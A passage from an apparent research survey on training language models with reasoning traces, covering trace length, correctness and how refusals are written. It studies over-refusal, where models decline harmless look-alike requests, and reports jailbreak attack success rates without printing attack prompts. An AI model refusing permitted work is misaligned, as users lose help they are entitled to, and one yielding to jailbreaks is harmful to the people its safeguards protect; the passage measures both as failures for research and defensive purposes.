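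In *Investigating the Benefits of Free Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained models on two sets of common-sense questions and excluded the effect of explanations that merely gave away the answer. Including explanations for only 5% of the examples improved performance by 47% on one set and 57% on the other. Explanations from people worked better than ones from T5, an early language model. Poor reasoning in the training data may therefore account for some of the negative results, although Zhu and colleagues found the same mixed pattern with reasoning written by three different models.

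Recent results conflict more directly. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), models trained on labels with explanations outperformed models trained on labels alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and task. Several language models worked together to generate the training data. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), which covers industrial equipment monitoring, the effect of including reasoning depended on the student model. With the same teacher and task, removing the reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 5.2% but slightly improved Ministral-8B's. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* recommends trying answers alone first because they are cheaper.

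Reasoning traces helped more clearly when a model had to weigh evidence. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from sources that could contradict each other, and to decline when they should not answer. Both models did better on every measure when trained on traces. The share of refusals that were required improved most, rising by 18.6 points for Llama and 19.6 for Qwen. Answer quality rose by 11.6 and 16.8 points, respectively. The training sets with traces had 3% to 6% more source examples, which is unlikely to explain differences this large.

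This result suggests that reasoning may help with more than calculation. Comparing sources also involves intermediate results, such as which sources agree and whether any of them answers the question. Labeling sentiment requires no such comparison. Assistants often have to decide whether to answer or decline, so for alignment, that decision may be a better guide to when reasoning helps than mathematics or topic classification.

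### What a model loses when it trains on answers alone

Including reasoning can be useful even when it isn't needed for accuracy, because a model trained only on labels can lose the ability to explain them. *TLRD* (2026) finetuned models to make predictions from tables of data, and some did well when trained on labels alone. But when asked to explain their predictions, models trained this way often gave malformed output or just another label. Gemma 3-12B sometimes gave reasons, but its score on a dataset from the dating site OkCupid then fell to 49.0, below its score before finetuning.

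*Why2Speak* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Training on the decision alone improved the model's direct decisions but suppressed its reasoning, which people could have used to check those decisions. To preserve the reasoning, the researchers then trained the model on traces it had written itself before reaching the right decision. It continued to reason in about 99% of cases but got no better at the difficult ones, perhaps because the traces came only from decisions it already got right.

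A developer who needs visible reasoning may therefore want to include reasoning traces even for tasks where they don't improve accuracy. Training on labels alone suits a narrow classifier that nobody will ask for an explanation, but it is riskier for an assistant that has to do many things.

### Open-ended scientific problems

Most of these experiments use questions with a single right answer. Cohen and Hope (2026), in *MUSE*, tested the more open-ended task of proposing solutions to technical problems in science. They extracted 32,557 problems from research papers, each with the solution the scientists had used and their reasons for choosing it. The reasons averaged 58 words.

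The experiment used two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses. One copy of each learned to give only the solution, and another learned to give the reasons first. Each copy went through SFT and then RL. GPT-5 graded their proposals for 156 new problems on a scale of 1 to 10, without being shown which model had written them.

| Model and measure | Before training | Solution only | Reasons, then solution |
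|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, novelty | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3, feasibility | 7.21 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| Qwen3, technical detail | 4.53 | 3.22 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek version, novelty | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.73 |
| DeepSeek version, feasibility | 6.34 | 6.34 | 6.32 |
| DeepSeek version, technical detail | 3.01 | 2.98 | 2.96 |

Including the reasons clearly helped Qwen3. The copy trained on solutions with reasons gave the better solution to 63% of the problems, compared with 21% for the copy trained on solutions alone. For the DeepSeek version, none of the differences between the two copies was statistically significant.

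The benefit to Qwen3 did not depend on difficulty. Cohen and Hope had another model rate how complex each problem was, and the ratings had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05). They also tested 14 possible predictors on one part of the data and checked them on the rest, and no property of the problems reliably predicted the gain. Training on reasons helped more when it led a model to give a more developed solution, which a developer can see only after training. These results don't refute Zhu and colleagues' comparison between tasks, because problems within one demanding task may vary too little for difficulty to matter.

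Neither way of training clearly improved on the original model, and both lowered Qwen3's scores. Qwen3 could already reason at length, and the training may have replaced some of that reasoning with much shorter text extracted from papers. The reasons were also imperfect. In an audit of 200 records, a judge model found that 74% gave the scientists' own justification and 62% were correct in every respect. Adding reasons to the data for a model that already reasons well is therefore justified only if the finetuned model beats both the original model and one trained on answers alone.

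## How detailed should the reasoning be?

Training on longer reasoning traces doesn't reliably produce better models. In mathematics, where researchers have run most of the experiments, a trace's content matters more than its length. Traces that keep jumping between ideas can train a model to do the same, while checking a result seems to be worth the extra tokens. The right amount of detail also depends on the model being trained, because small models often get worse when they train on a few thousand long traces.

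### Three kinds of detail

A reasoning trace can be detailed by having many tokens, many steps, or a lot of exploring and checking. Suppose a shop sells 3 pens for 2 dollars, and the question is what 12 pens cost.

| Style | Solution |
|---|---|
| Terse | 12 ÷ 3 × 2 = 8 dollars. |
| Stepwise | 12 pens make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 sets of three. Each set costs 2 dollars. The total is 4 × 2 = 8 dollars. |
| Exploratory | Perhaps start with the price of one pen. That is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67 dollars, so 12 pens cost 8.04 dollars. That looks like a rounding error. Alternatively, count sets of three. There are 4, so the total is 8 dollars. Check: 8 dollars buys 4 sets, which is 12 pens. |

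The stepwise solution includes an intermediate result that the terse one leaves out. The exploratory solution contains an abandoned method, a second method and a check of the answer. A writer could also double the length of the stepwise solution by using fuller sentences, without adding a step or a check. Experiments that compare "long" and "short" traces often change all three kinds of detail at once, so it is hard to tell which one affected the results.

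### The same problems from two teachers

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared reasoning traces from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They collected about 500,000 hard mathematics problems and used only traces that reached the right answer, with the same problems for both models. They then finetuned one copy of each of four base models on DeepSeek-R1's traces and another on gpt-oss-120b's, with the same settings and about the same number of training steps. The table shows average accuracy on five tests, most of which consist of competition problems.

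| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Every student did better with gpt-oss's traces. For the three Qwen students, the two sets of traces gave almost the same accuracy on MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, so the difference came from harder problems. Neither training for longer nor raising the students' response limit from 32,000 tokens to 96,000 closed the gap.

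However, the training loss was lower on R1's traces, where it fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, than on gpt-oss's, where it fell only to about 0.6. This is surprising, because Ren and colleagues had found that students learn better from text already familiar to them.

R1's traces seem to have a lower average loss because they contain more routine text, such as simple arithmetic. After training on R1's traces, about 75% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1. On a sample of words that steer the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus", the average losses were much closer, at 1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss. A developer who chose the teacher with the lowest training loss would have chosen R1, the worse teacher.

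### Frequent branching

Li, Xi and colleagues compared 100 traces from each teacher, on the same problems, by splitting them into steps of about a sentence. Another model labelled each step as proposing an idea, deducing something, verifying a result or backtracking. Its labels matched those of human experts on 92.5% of 200 sampled steps.

R1 proposed an idea in 33.3% of its steps, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss, and followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34%. R1's traces were also longer, averaging 260 steps to gpt-oss's 113. They contained nearly twice as many deductive steps as gpt-oss's (about 161 per trace), but more than three times as many proposals (about 87, compared with 25).

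The researchers think students pick up the habit of following one proposal with another, and spend their responses on ideas they never work through. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B did this more often on competition problems after training on R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss's.

They tested the explanation by randomly deleting 10% of the steps in every trace and retraining the students. Accuracy fell markedly with gpt-oss's traces, but with R1's it barely changed and rose on a few tests. R1's traces therefore contained many steps the student didn't need, although unnecessary steps may be harmless.

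Filtering gave better evidence that branching is harmful. The researchers measured branching in R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% when trained on all the traces, 59.6% when trained on the half with the least branching, and 56.2% when trained on the half with the most. For Qwen2.5-7B with the higher token limit, removing the 10% of traces with the most branching raised the average from 54.9% to 58.5%.

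Removing the longest 20% of traces instead lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so the gain from filtering didn't come from shorter traces. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, which would make them especially useful.

Branching may explain only part of the gap between the teachers. The best filter recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points that Qwen3-8B lost by training on R1's traces. Keyword search is a crude way to find branching, so the true effect could be larger. The researchers tried filtering on two Qwen models, but not on Llama, which had by far the largest gap.

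### A comparison that found little difference

Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, had earlier compared the same two teachers and found that models trained on either one's responses reached similar accuracy. They finetuned two base models with 12 billion parameters, Mistral-Nemo and Nemotron Nano, using 242,000 mathematics problems that both teachers had solved. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. On MATH-500, Mistral-Nemo scored 88.0% with R1's traces and 88.8% with gpt-oss's, while Nemotron Nano scored 99.0% with R1's and 98.0% with gpt-oss's.

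The two studies may disagree because they measured accuracy differently. Li, Xi and colleagues averaged over all of a student's tries, while Shmidman and colleagues used pass@8, which requires only one success in eight tries. Suppose one student has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each try, and another has a 30% chance. Their pass@8 scores would be 99.6% and 94.2%, so a 20-point difference in average accuracy would shrink to about 5 points.

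Even if the accuracy was the same, the students trained on R1's traces wrote about four times as many tokens as those trained on gpt-oss's. Nemotron Nano used an average of 2,010 tokens on each school mathematics problem after training on R1's traces, compared with 375 after training on gpt-oss's. It had already been trained on R1's reasoning at an earlier stage, so a model that has learned a wordy style can still learn a shorter one.

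### Does length itself help?

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the accuracy of R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss rose with the length of their reasoning traces up to a point and then fell. Correct traces were also shorter on average than incorrect ones. These findings don't show that long reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when its attempt is already going badly.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to remove this confusion. They had 25 models answer each problem many times, then paired a shorter response with one from the same model that was at least 1.5 times as long. A judge model confirmed that both responses followed the same plan, so they differed mainly in how much the model wrote while carrying out the plan.

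Among 13 reasoning models trained by various developers, the longer responses were 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500, which is practically no difference. Among five models that DeepSeek finetuned on R1's traces, the longer responses were 1.9 points more accurate. Some models without reasoning training also benefited from longer responses on school mathematics, but as a group these models did not benefit on MATH-500.

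The researchers then had a model label what the extra tokens contained, without telling it which response was right. The longer response was no more likely to be correct when the extra tokens restated or elaborated on a point. In the DeepSeek models, it was correct more often when they verified a step or substituted the answer back into the problem.

In a second experiment, models finished traces that had been rewritten in concise and wordy versions with the same reasoning. The wordy versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The quality of the writing seemed to matter, since padding a concise trace with fluent text that contained no reasoning had little effect. On a set of common-sense questions, wordier reasoning lowered accuracy for two of the four model families tested.

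Wang and Reid measured the effect of the text in a model's context when it answers, without training any models. Finetuning on a long trace also changes what the model will write later and how much of the loss comes from the answer. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about training data, but they suggest keeping the checks in a trace and leaving out the padding.

The comparison of R1 and gpt-oss is consistent with this. Verifying and backtracking together made up about 5% of R1's steps and 3% of gpt-oss's, so they account for very little of the extra length in R1's traces.

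### Small students and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, finetuned ten models on long or short solutions to 7,500 competition problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model of the same size. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for the six Qwen2.5 students.

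| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The four Llama students followed the same pattern. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter models did better with short traces, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models did better with long ones. Size was not the only factor, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject.

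Small students could still benefit from some long solutions. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 when one in five of its training solutions was long, higher than when they were all long or all short. But the two teachers' solutions differed in more than length, so some of the results may reflect how familiar each teacher's writing was to the students.

The amount of data matters too. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) finetuned nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 of R1's traces. With 8,000 traces, accuracy on three mathematics tests fell in every model family. Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%.

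Accuracy recovered with more data, and larger models recovered sooner. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly above its own after 32,000. The two weakest models were still below their original accuracy after 220,000 traces, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma 3 1B at 15%, down from 24%. The 7,500 examples that Li, Yue and colleagues used may therefore have been too few for some of their small student models to benefit from long traces.

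Luo and colleagues argue that small models copy the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. After training on 8,000 traces, the Qwen models reconsidered or rechecked something in about 75% of their responses, up from under 5%. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest.

More steps mean more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, the probability that all $n$ steps are right is

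$$q^n$$

If each step independently has a probability $q = 0.99$ of being right, a chain of 10 steps has a 90% chance of containing no mistakes, and a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance. Checking should catch some mistakes, but a model has to learn to check properly. One study tested finetuned models on chains of 5 to 15 arithmetic operations, which require little knowledge or planning. After Qwen2.5-7B was finetuned on 8,000 reasoning traces, its responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 and its accuracy dropped by 30%. In the examples the researchers read, models at this stage repeatedly wrote "wait" and restated equations, but kept making similar mistakes. A model trained on 64,000 traces checked its steps more effectively.

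The training settings may account for some of the damage. Luo and colleagues used batches of 8 examples for the smallest dataset and 128 for the largest, with the same learning rate. Smaller batches give noisier updates, so the models trained on 8,000 traces had noisier updates as well as less data.

A lower score after SFT can also be worth accepting if RL comes next. For Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, RL gave worse results after SFT on 8,000 traces than with no SFT, but much better results after SFT on 128,000. After the larger SFT run, the 0.5-billion-parameter model was still less accurate than it had been originally, but after RL it scored 13% higher than the same model trained with RL alone.

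### What shortening traces costs

Student models copy the length of the reasoning traces they train on. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) cut tokens from solutions to school mathematics problems before training. A student trained on the full solutions wrote an average of 189 tokens, and one trained on solutions cut to 70% of their length wrote 134.

How much a developer can safely cut depends on the traces and the task. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that students kept their accuracy under heavier cuts when the original traces were long. Accuracy fell sooner in mathematics than on general tests, probably because a small error early in a calculation carries through to the end. The paper also found that long traces repeat their essential reasoning in different words, so deleting one kind of step, such as remarks about the model's own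 progress, would not remove all the redundancy.

Another approach is to ask the teacher for short traces from the start. In *CAC-CoT*, Choi, Kwon and Lee (2025) told Gemini 2.0 Flash to limit the length of each trace and the number of checks, and to stop if it reached the same answer more than once. They also supplied set phrases for reconsidering or confirming a step. The resulting dataset, which includes some examples from existing datasets, has 1,391 traces with an average of 1,843 tokens. The three datasets they compared it with averaged between 4,452 and 9,292 tokens.

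In the paper's results, training on the compact traces led to lower accuracy on hard questions than training on longer ones, although the abstract describes the result as more efficient reasoning "without loss of accuracy". Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.1% on five hard tests before this training and 50.4% after training on the compact traces, while models of the same size trained on the three datasets with longer traces averaged 54.6% to 57.6%. On MATH-500, training on the compact traces lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 75% to 68%, while the models trained on longer traces scored 78% to 80%.

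The compact traces worked well on easy questions in English. The student scored 86% with an average of 286 reasoning tokens, while the other three models scored 49%, 68% and 88% and used between 881 and 1,140.

Choi and colleagues also kept the limits on length but dropped the set phrases for reconsidering and confirming. The traces shrank to 1,228 tokens, and the student's score rose to 93% on easy questions but fell to 45.4% on hard ones. The datasets had different teachers and sizes, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, a general assistant gets both kinds of question, and these results suggest that its training data should use short traces for easy prompts and longer ones for hard prompts.

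### Does the reasoning have to be correct?

A trace can reach a wrong answer and still contain mostly sound reasoning. To test whether such traces are useful, *Shape of Thought* had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model try each training problem 64 times. For problems with both right and wrong answers, the researchers chose one trace of each kind. They also had the model write traces that were flawed throughout, with made-up formulas and false claims, and mixed these with traces that had right answers. The table shows the best accuracy a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached on MATH-500 after training on each set.

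| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17% |
| Model-written, right answers | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% flawed throughout, the rest with right answers | 18% |
| 50% flawed throughout | 14% |
| 75% flawed throughout | 12% |
| 100% flawed throughout | 8% |

The student could tolerate some bad reasoning, but training only on flawed traces made it worse than it was before training, when it solved 12% of the problems. Research by Havrilla and Iyer, which *Shape of Thought* cites, had similarly found that models can learn from data with many isolated calculation errors, but that even a few logical errors that spoil every later step do considerable harm.

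When both kinds of trace came from the same teacher, training on traces with right answers usually still worked better. On Countdown, an arithmetic game, the student scored 36% with right answers and 16% with wrong ones. School mathematics was an exception, with scores of 38% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones, but each of those training sets had only 594 examples.

The training loss did not reveal bad reasoning. It started at 0.57 for traces with correct answers, 0.59 for traces flawed throughout, and 0.86 for the human-written solutions. A low loss can simply mean that the text resembles the student model's own output.

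Checking the final answer is not a reliable test of the reasoning either. The researchers read ten of the Gemma teacher's traces with right answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. Of ten with wrong answers, six had only minor flaws. One question asked how many ways a student could choose four courses from six, if one had to be English and at least one had to be mathematics. The trace counted the same three combinations three times and missed the other six, but still reached the right answer of nine.

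These results are a reason to check the steps of a trace where possible, but they don't justify keeping wrong conclusions in alignment data. A mathematics student can learn a useful method from a solution that ends with an arithmetic error. But if a trace reasons carefully about a dangerous request and then decides to help, SFT would train the model to reproduce the behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

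## Should refusals come with reasons?

Models usually learn to refuse more accurately from responses that contain reasons than from a fixed refusal. The reasons can go in a reasoning trace before a short refusal or in the reply itself, and they needn't be long. In the most direct comparison, training responses of about 150 tokens protected models nearly as well as 400-token responses. The data should also include harmless requests that look harmful, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse those too.

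### What a fixed refusal teaches

Suppose a developer finetunes a model on a thousand harmful requests, each paired with the reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The loss falls once the model can tell which prompts get this reply, however it does so. If most of those prompts contain words such as "kill" or "steal", the model can rely on those words alone. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, which is an example of over-refusal. It may also help with a harmful request that avoids the words. Researchers measure this second failure by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful response. Many such tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

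Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, finetuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless look-alikes also rose above 20%. The two rates climbed together as training went on. Their explanation is that training on one prompt changes the response to another in proportion to how similar the model finds them:

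$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $x$ is the training prompt, $y$ is its response, $x'$ is the other prompt, and $K$ measures how similarly the two prompts change the model's parameters. One harmful prompt asks about "terminating people I don't like", and a harmless one asks how to eliminate jobs at a company. Prompts like these were already similar by this measure before SFT, and SFT hardly changed that, so training on more refusals doesn't teach the model to tell them apart. Lu and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding a stage before SFT that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt.

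A model trained to refuse harmful prompts can also learn to refuse the harmless phrases in them. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, includes "can you help me" and "create a video". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to keep only their harmless content. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses requests, refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before finetuning. It refused all of them after SFT on refusals alone, and 71% when the training data also included ordinary helpful examples.

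The remedy was to train on helpful answers to prompts that resemble the harmful ones. With about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca alongside the refusals, the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With just 248 harmless examples built from the harmful prompts, it refused 1%. The change made the model slightly less safe, raising the average attack success rate from 0.5% to 4.4%. Over-refusal also remained common in a harder test, where the model still refused 59% of the prompts.

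### Do refusals depend on reasoning?

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested whether chat models use reasoning to recognise harm. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, some to tell safe answers from unsafe ones and others to tell true answers from false ones in reasoning problems. They disabled the parts of the early layers that were most informative about the reasoning problems. Accuracy on those problems fell to about chance, but the classifiers still identified unsafe answers almost perfectly. The models' own answers on benchmarks showed the same pattern.

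This suggests that refusals don't depend on the processes the models use for reasoning problems. To test whether they should, Hu and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on safety data with and without reasoning traces. The average attack success rate was 26.0% without traces and 7.6% with them. For harmful requests in their original wording, the rates were 43.9% without traces and 14.1% with them. General ability was about the same either way.

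The reasoning did not always determine the answer. In about 15% of the remaining failures, the model reasoned correctly and then gave an unsafe answer, or reasoned badly and gave a safe one. Hu and colleagues added preference training to address these cases, weighting the reasoning and the answer separately according to which was more harmful.

### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so safety results mean little without a test of over-refusal. The usual tests consist of harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest, one of the most common, has 250 such prompts, written by hand.

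Results from different tests aren't comparable. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave five test sets to the same group of models and found average refusal rates between 6% and 40%. Their own set had the highest rate, partly because it included only prompts that at least one of several models had refused. They then tested 29 models on that set. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. Size did not predict compliance, since a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 78% and one with 405 billion complied with 56%.

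Deciding what counts as a refusal is also hard. Some researchers search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a reply can avoid these phrases and still withhold what the user wanted. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calls this pseudo-compliance. In its example, a model asked how to shoot a goal in football apologises for having no physical abilities, then offers general tips. Human raters found that one of the paper's models complied with 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A judge model's figure was 81% with criteria meant for harmful requests and 71% with stricter ones.

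### Six ways to write a refusal

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared six kinds of safety data for models that already reason before they answer. Each training set had 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts, plus helpful responses to 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. The researchers finetuned four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on each set.

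DeepSeek-R1 wrote three sets with long traces. It received only the prompt for the first set, and instructions to watch for risks for the second. For the third, the instructions also said to refuse harmful requests immediately, without considering other ways to help. GPT-4o wrote two sets, one with short traces and one that followed a template for checking the request against eight categories of harm. The last set had an empty thinking section and a fixed refusal.

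The table gives averages over the four models. The attack success rate covers 50 harmful requests, each in its original form and under two jailbreak methods. The reasoning score is the average of two mathematics tests and a coding test.

| Safety responses | Average length in tokens | Attack success | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | – | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
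| Fixed refusal, no reasoning | 17 | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0 |
| Short reasoning | 155 | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
| Template | 176 | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1 |
| Long, told to refuse immediately | 397 | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| Long, told to watch for risks | 435 | 11.5% | 5.5% | 65.1 |
| Long, no instructions | 566 | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0 |

Short and template reasoning worked about as well as the best long reasoning. The long traces included more interpretations of a request, such as that the user might only be curious, but this rarely changed the verdict.

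Fixed refusals failed on three of the four models. The attack success rate stayed at 63.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and was still 34.7% and 26.7% for the other two. On Qwen3-14B it fell to 1.3%, the lowest figure for that model, but the coding score also dropped from 63.9 to 25.9. The 32-billion-parameter model also lost 40 points on MATH-500.

A likely reason is that an empty thinking section forces the model to recognise harm before reasoning. After this training, the models tended either to skip the reasoning and refuse, or to miss the harm and reason towards a harmful response. Qwen3-14B may also have learned to skip its reasoning on coding problems.

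Different teachers wrote the short and long traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The 7-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 14.7% when trained on short traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4o's. With long traces, the rate was 14.7% for those Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote under the strictest instructions, compared with 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1's. The choice of teacher therefore mattered more than trace length.

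The over-refusal figures are probably too favourable, since the models were trained on 100 XSTest prompts and tested on the other 150. Those 100 examples made a large difference. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate was only 1.3% to 2.0%, depending on the kind of reasoning, but it refused up to 54.7% of the harmless prompts.

### When the reasoning hesitates

The long traces written without instructions gave poor results even though a safety classifier had approved every one. Zhang, Loye and colleagues looked for patterns that could explain this. Some traces failed to recognise the danger, some added harmful details, and some reached a conclusion that the reply contradicted. The classifier removed most of these. But it let through traces that rejected the harmful request and then considered going along with harmless parts of the user's framing. Filtering raised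 the share of traces with this pattern, which the researchers call weak vacillation, from 33% to 66%.

The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on sets of 250 examples to test the effect of weak vacillation. Removing every other risky pattern did not lower the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%. A trace that is harmless in itself can therefore still be harmful training data, apparently because a model that learns to accept part of a harmful prompt may go on to accept the rest.

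Removing all the risky patterns would have left only 6.6% of the original traces. It was easier to change the teacher's instructions, so the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse immediately. Similarly, student models learn poor habits from mathematics traces full of abandoned ideas, but hesitation is riskier with harmful requests because a reasoning mistake can lead to a harmful response.

### Reasons in the reply

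To study stated reasons, Kim and Kim split each safety response into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the explanation that followed. A response with only the explanation still declines the request. For a prompt about making counterfeit money, the explanation is that counterfeiting is illegal and has serious consequences, and it includes no instructions.

The researchers finetuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety responses were written. The table shows how often each model complied with harmless prompts that look harmful, so higher is better. In the last column, the explanation names the action the user asked about.

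| Base model | Statement only | Statement, then reasons | Reasons only | Reasons that name the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 52% | 76% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 48% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 47% | 71% | 76% |

Adding reasons after a refusal statement did not help three of the four models. By the time a model reaches the explanation, it has already refused. If it has to start by explaining what is wrong with counterfeiting, it must first work out what the user is asking about. Consistent with this, moving the refusal statement to the end raised Llama's compliance from 40% to 56%. Explanations that referred only to "this kind of behavior" did worse than ones that named the action, with rates of 58% to 75%.

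The fixed wording seems to be much of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons, Llama's compliance fell from 65% to 45%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised compliance from 40% to 55%, still below the 65% for reasons alone.

They also tested whether a model associates the statement with particular words. They added it only to responses whose prompts contained one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", and left the other responses with only reasons. Compliance with harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word, and stayed between 88% and 90% when it wasn't. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when it was the chosen word, but also to 42% when any other word was.

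Length doesn't explain the advantage of giving reasons. Explanations cut to their first sentence were about as long as refusal statements, and models trained on them kept most or all of the improvement. The ranking stayed the same with up to 2,048 safety examples and with models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Dropping the statement had little effect on safety. Models trained on reasons alone complied with at most 6% of harmful requests in either of two tests, compared with at most 3% for those trained on a statement and reasons. When the reasons named the action, the highest rate was 8%. On four sets of jailbreaks, Llama complied with 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both. Mistral complied with 15% and 16%, respectively.

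These experiments started from base models and used SFT alone, so they don't show what would happen to an assistant that had already learned a standard refusal or went on to RL. They also didn't measure whether users understand a reply that explains the danger without an explicit refusal. A developer who wants an explicit refusal could put it after the reasons, with some increase in over-refusal.

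### Responses to borderline requests

Some requests are harmless under one reading and dangerous under another, so neither a flat refusal nor full compliance suits them. FalseReject has about 15,000 training prompts of this kind, in 44 categories. A model wrote the responses to a set structure. Each response distinguishes the safe reading from the unsafe one, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the other, and ends with a short summary and a reminder to take care.

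Zhang, Xu and colleagues finetuned five base models on 12,000 general examples with 1,300 of these added. They scored the results by a Useful Safety Rate, which sorts responses into refusal, full compliance and safe partial compliance. Partial compliance means engaging with the request while leaving out anything harmful. For harmful and harmless prompts, respectively, the rates are

$$\text{USR}_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{\text{refusals} + \text{partial}}{\text{all harmful prompts}} \qquad \text{USR}_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{\text{full} + \text{partial}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

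For Llama-3-8B, adding the FalseReject examples raised the rate for harmless prompts from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench's hard set. The rates for harmful prompts, already between 95% and 100%, rose slightly.

A second version of the data, with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, mainly improved safety. Llama-3-8B trained on general reasoning data alone responded safely to only 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a common test. Adding the FalseReject examples raised this to 100%. The model's rate for harmless prompts also reached 100% on both tests.

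The perfect scores on both kinds of prompt show that the models stopped refusing outright, but not that users got complete answers to simple harmless questions. Partial compliance counts as a success for both kinds, so a model that gave every prompt a cautious, partial answer would score 100% throughout. FalseReject trains models to answer in roughly that way. Under Kim and Kim's stricter criteria, a reply that dwells on risks instead of giving the information counts as a refusal.

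### Deliberative alignment

A model trained on examples of refusals has to guess the policy behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy itself, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI started with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gave this model a prompt together with the text of the relevant safety policy, and the model wrote a reasoning trace that referred to the policy, followed by a reply. A reward model that could also see the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the prompts and used what remained for SFT. In symbols,

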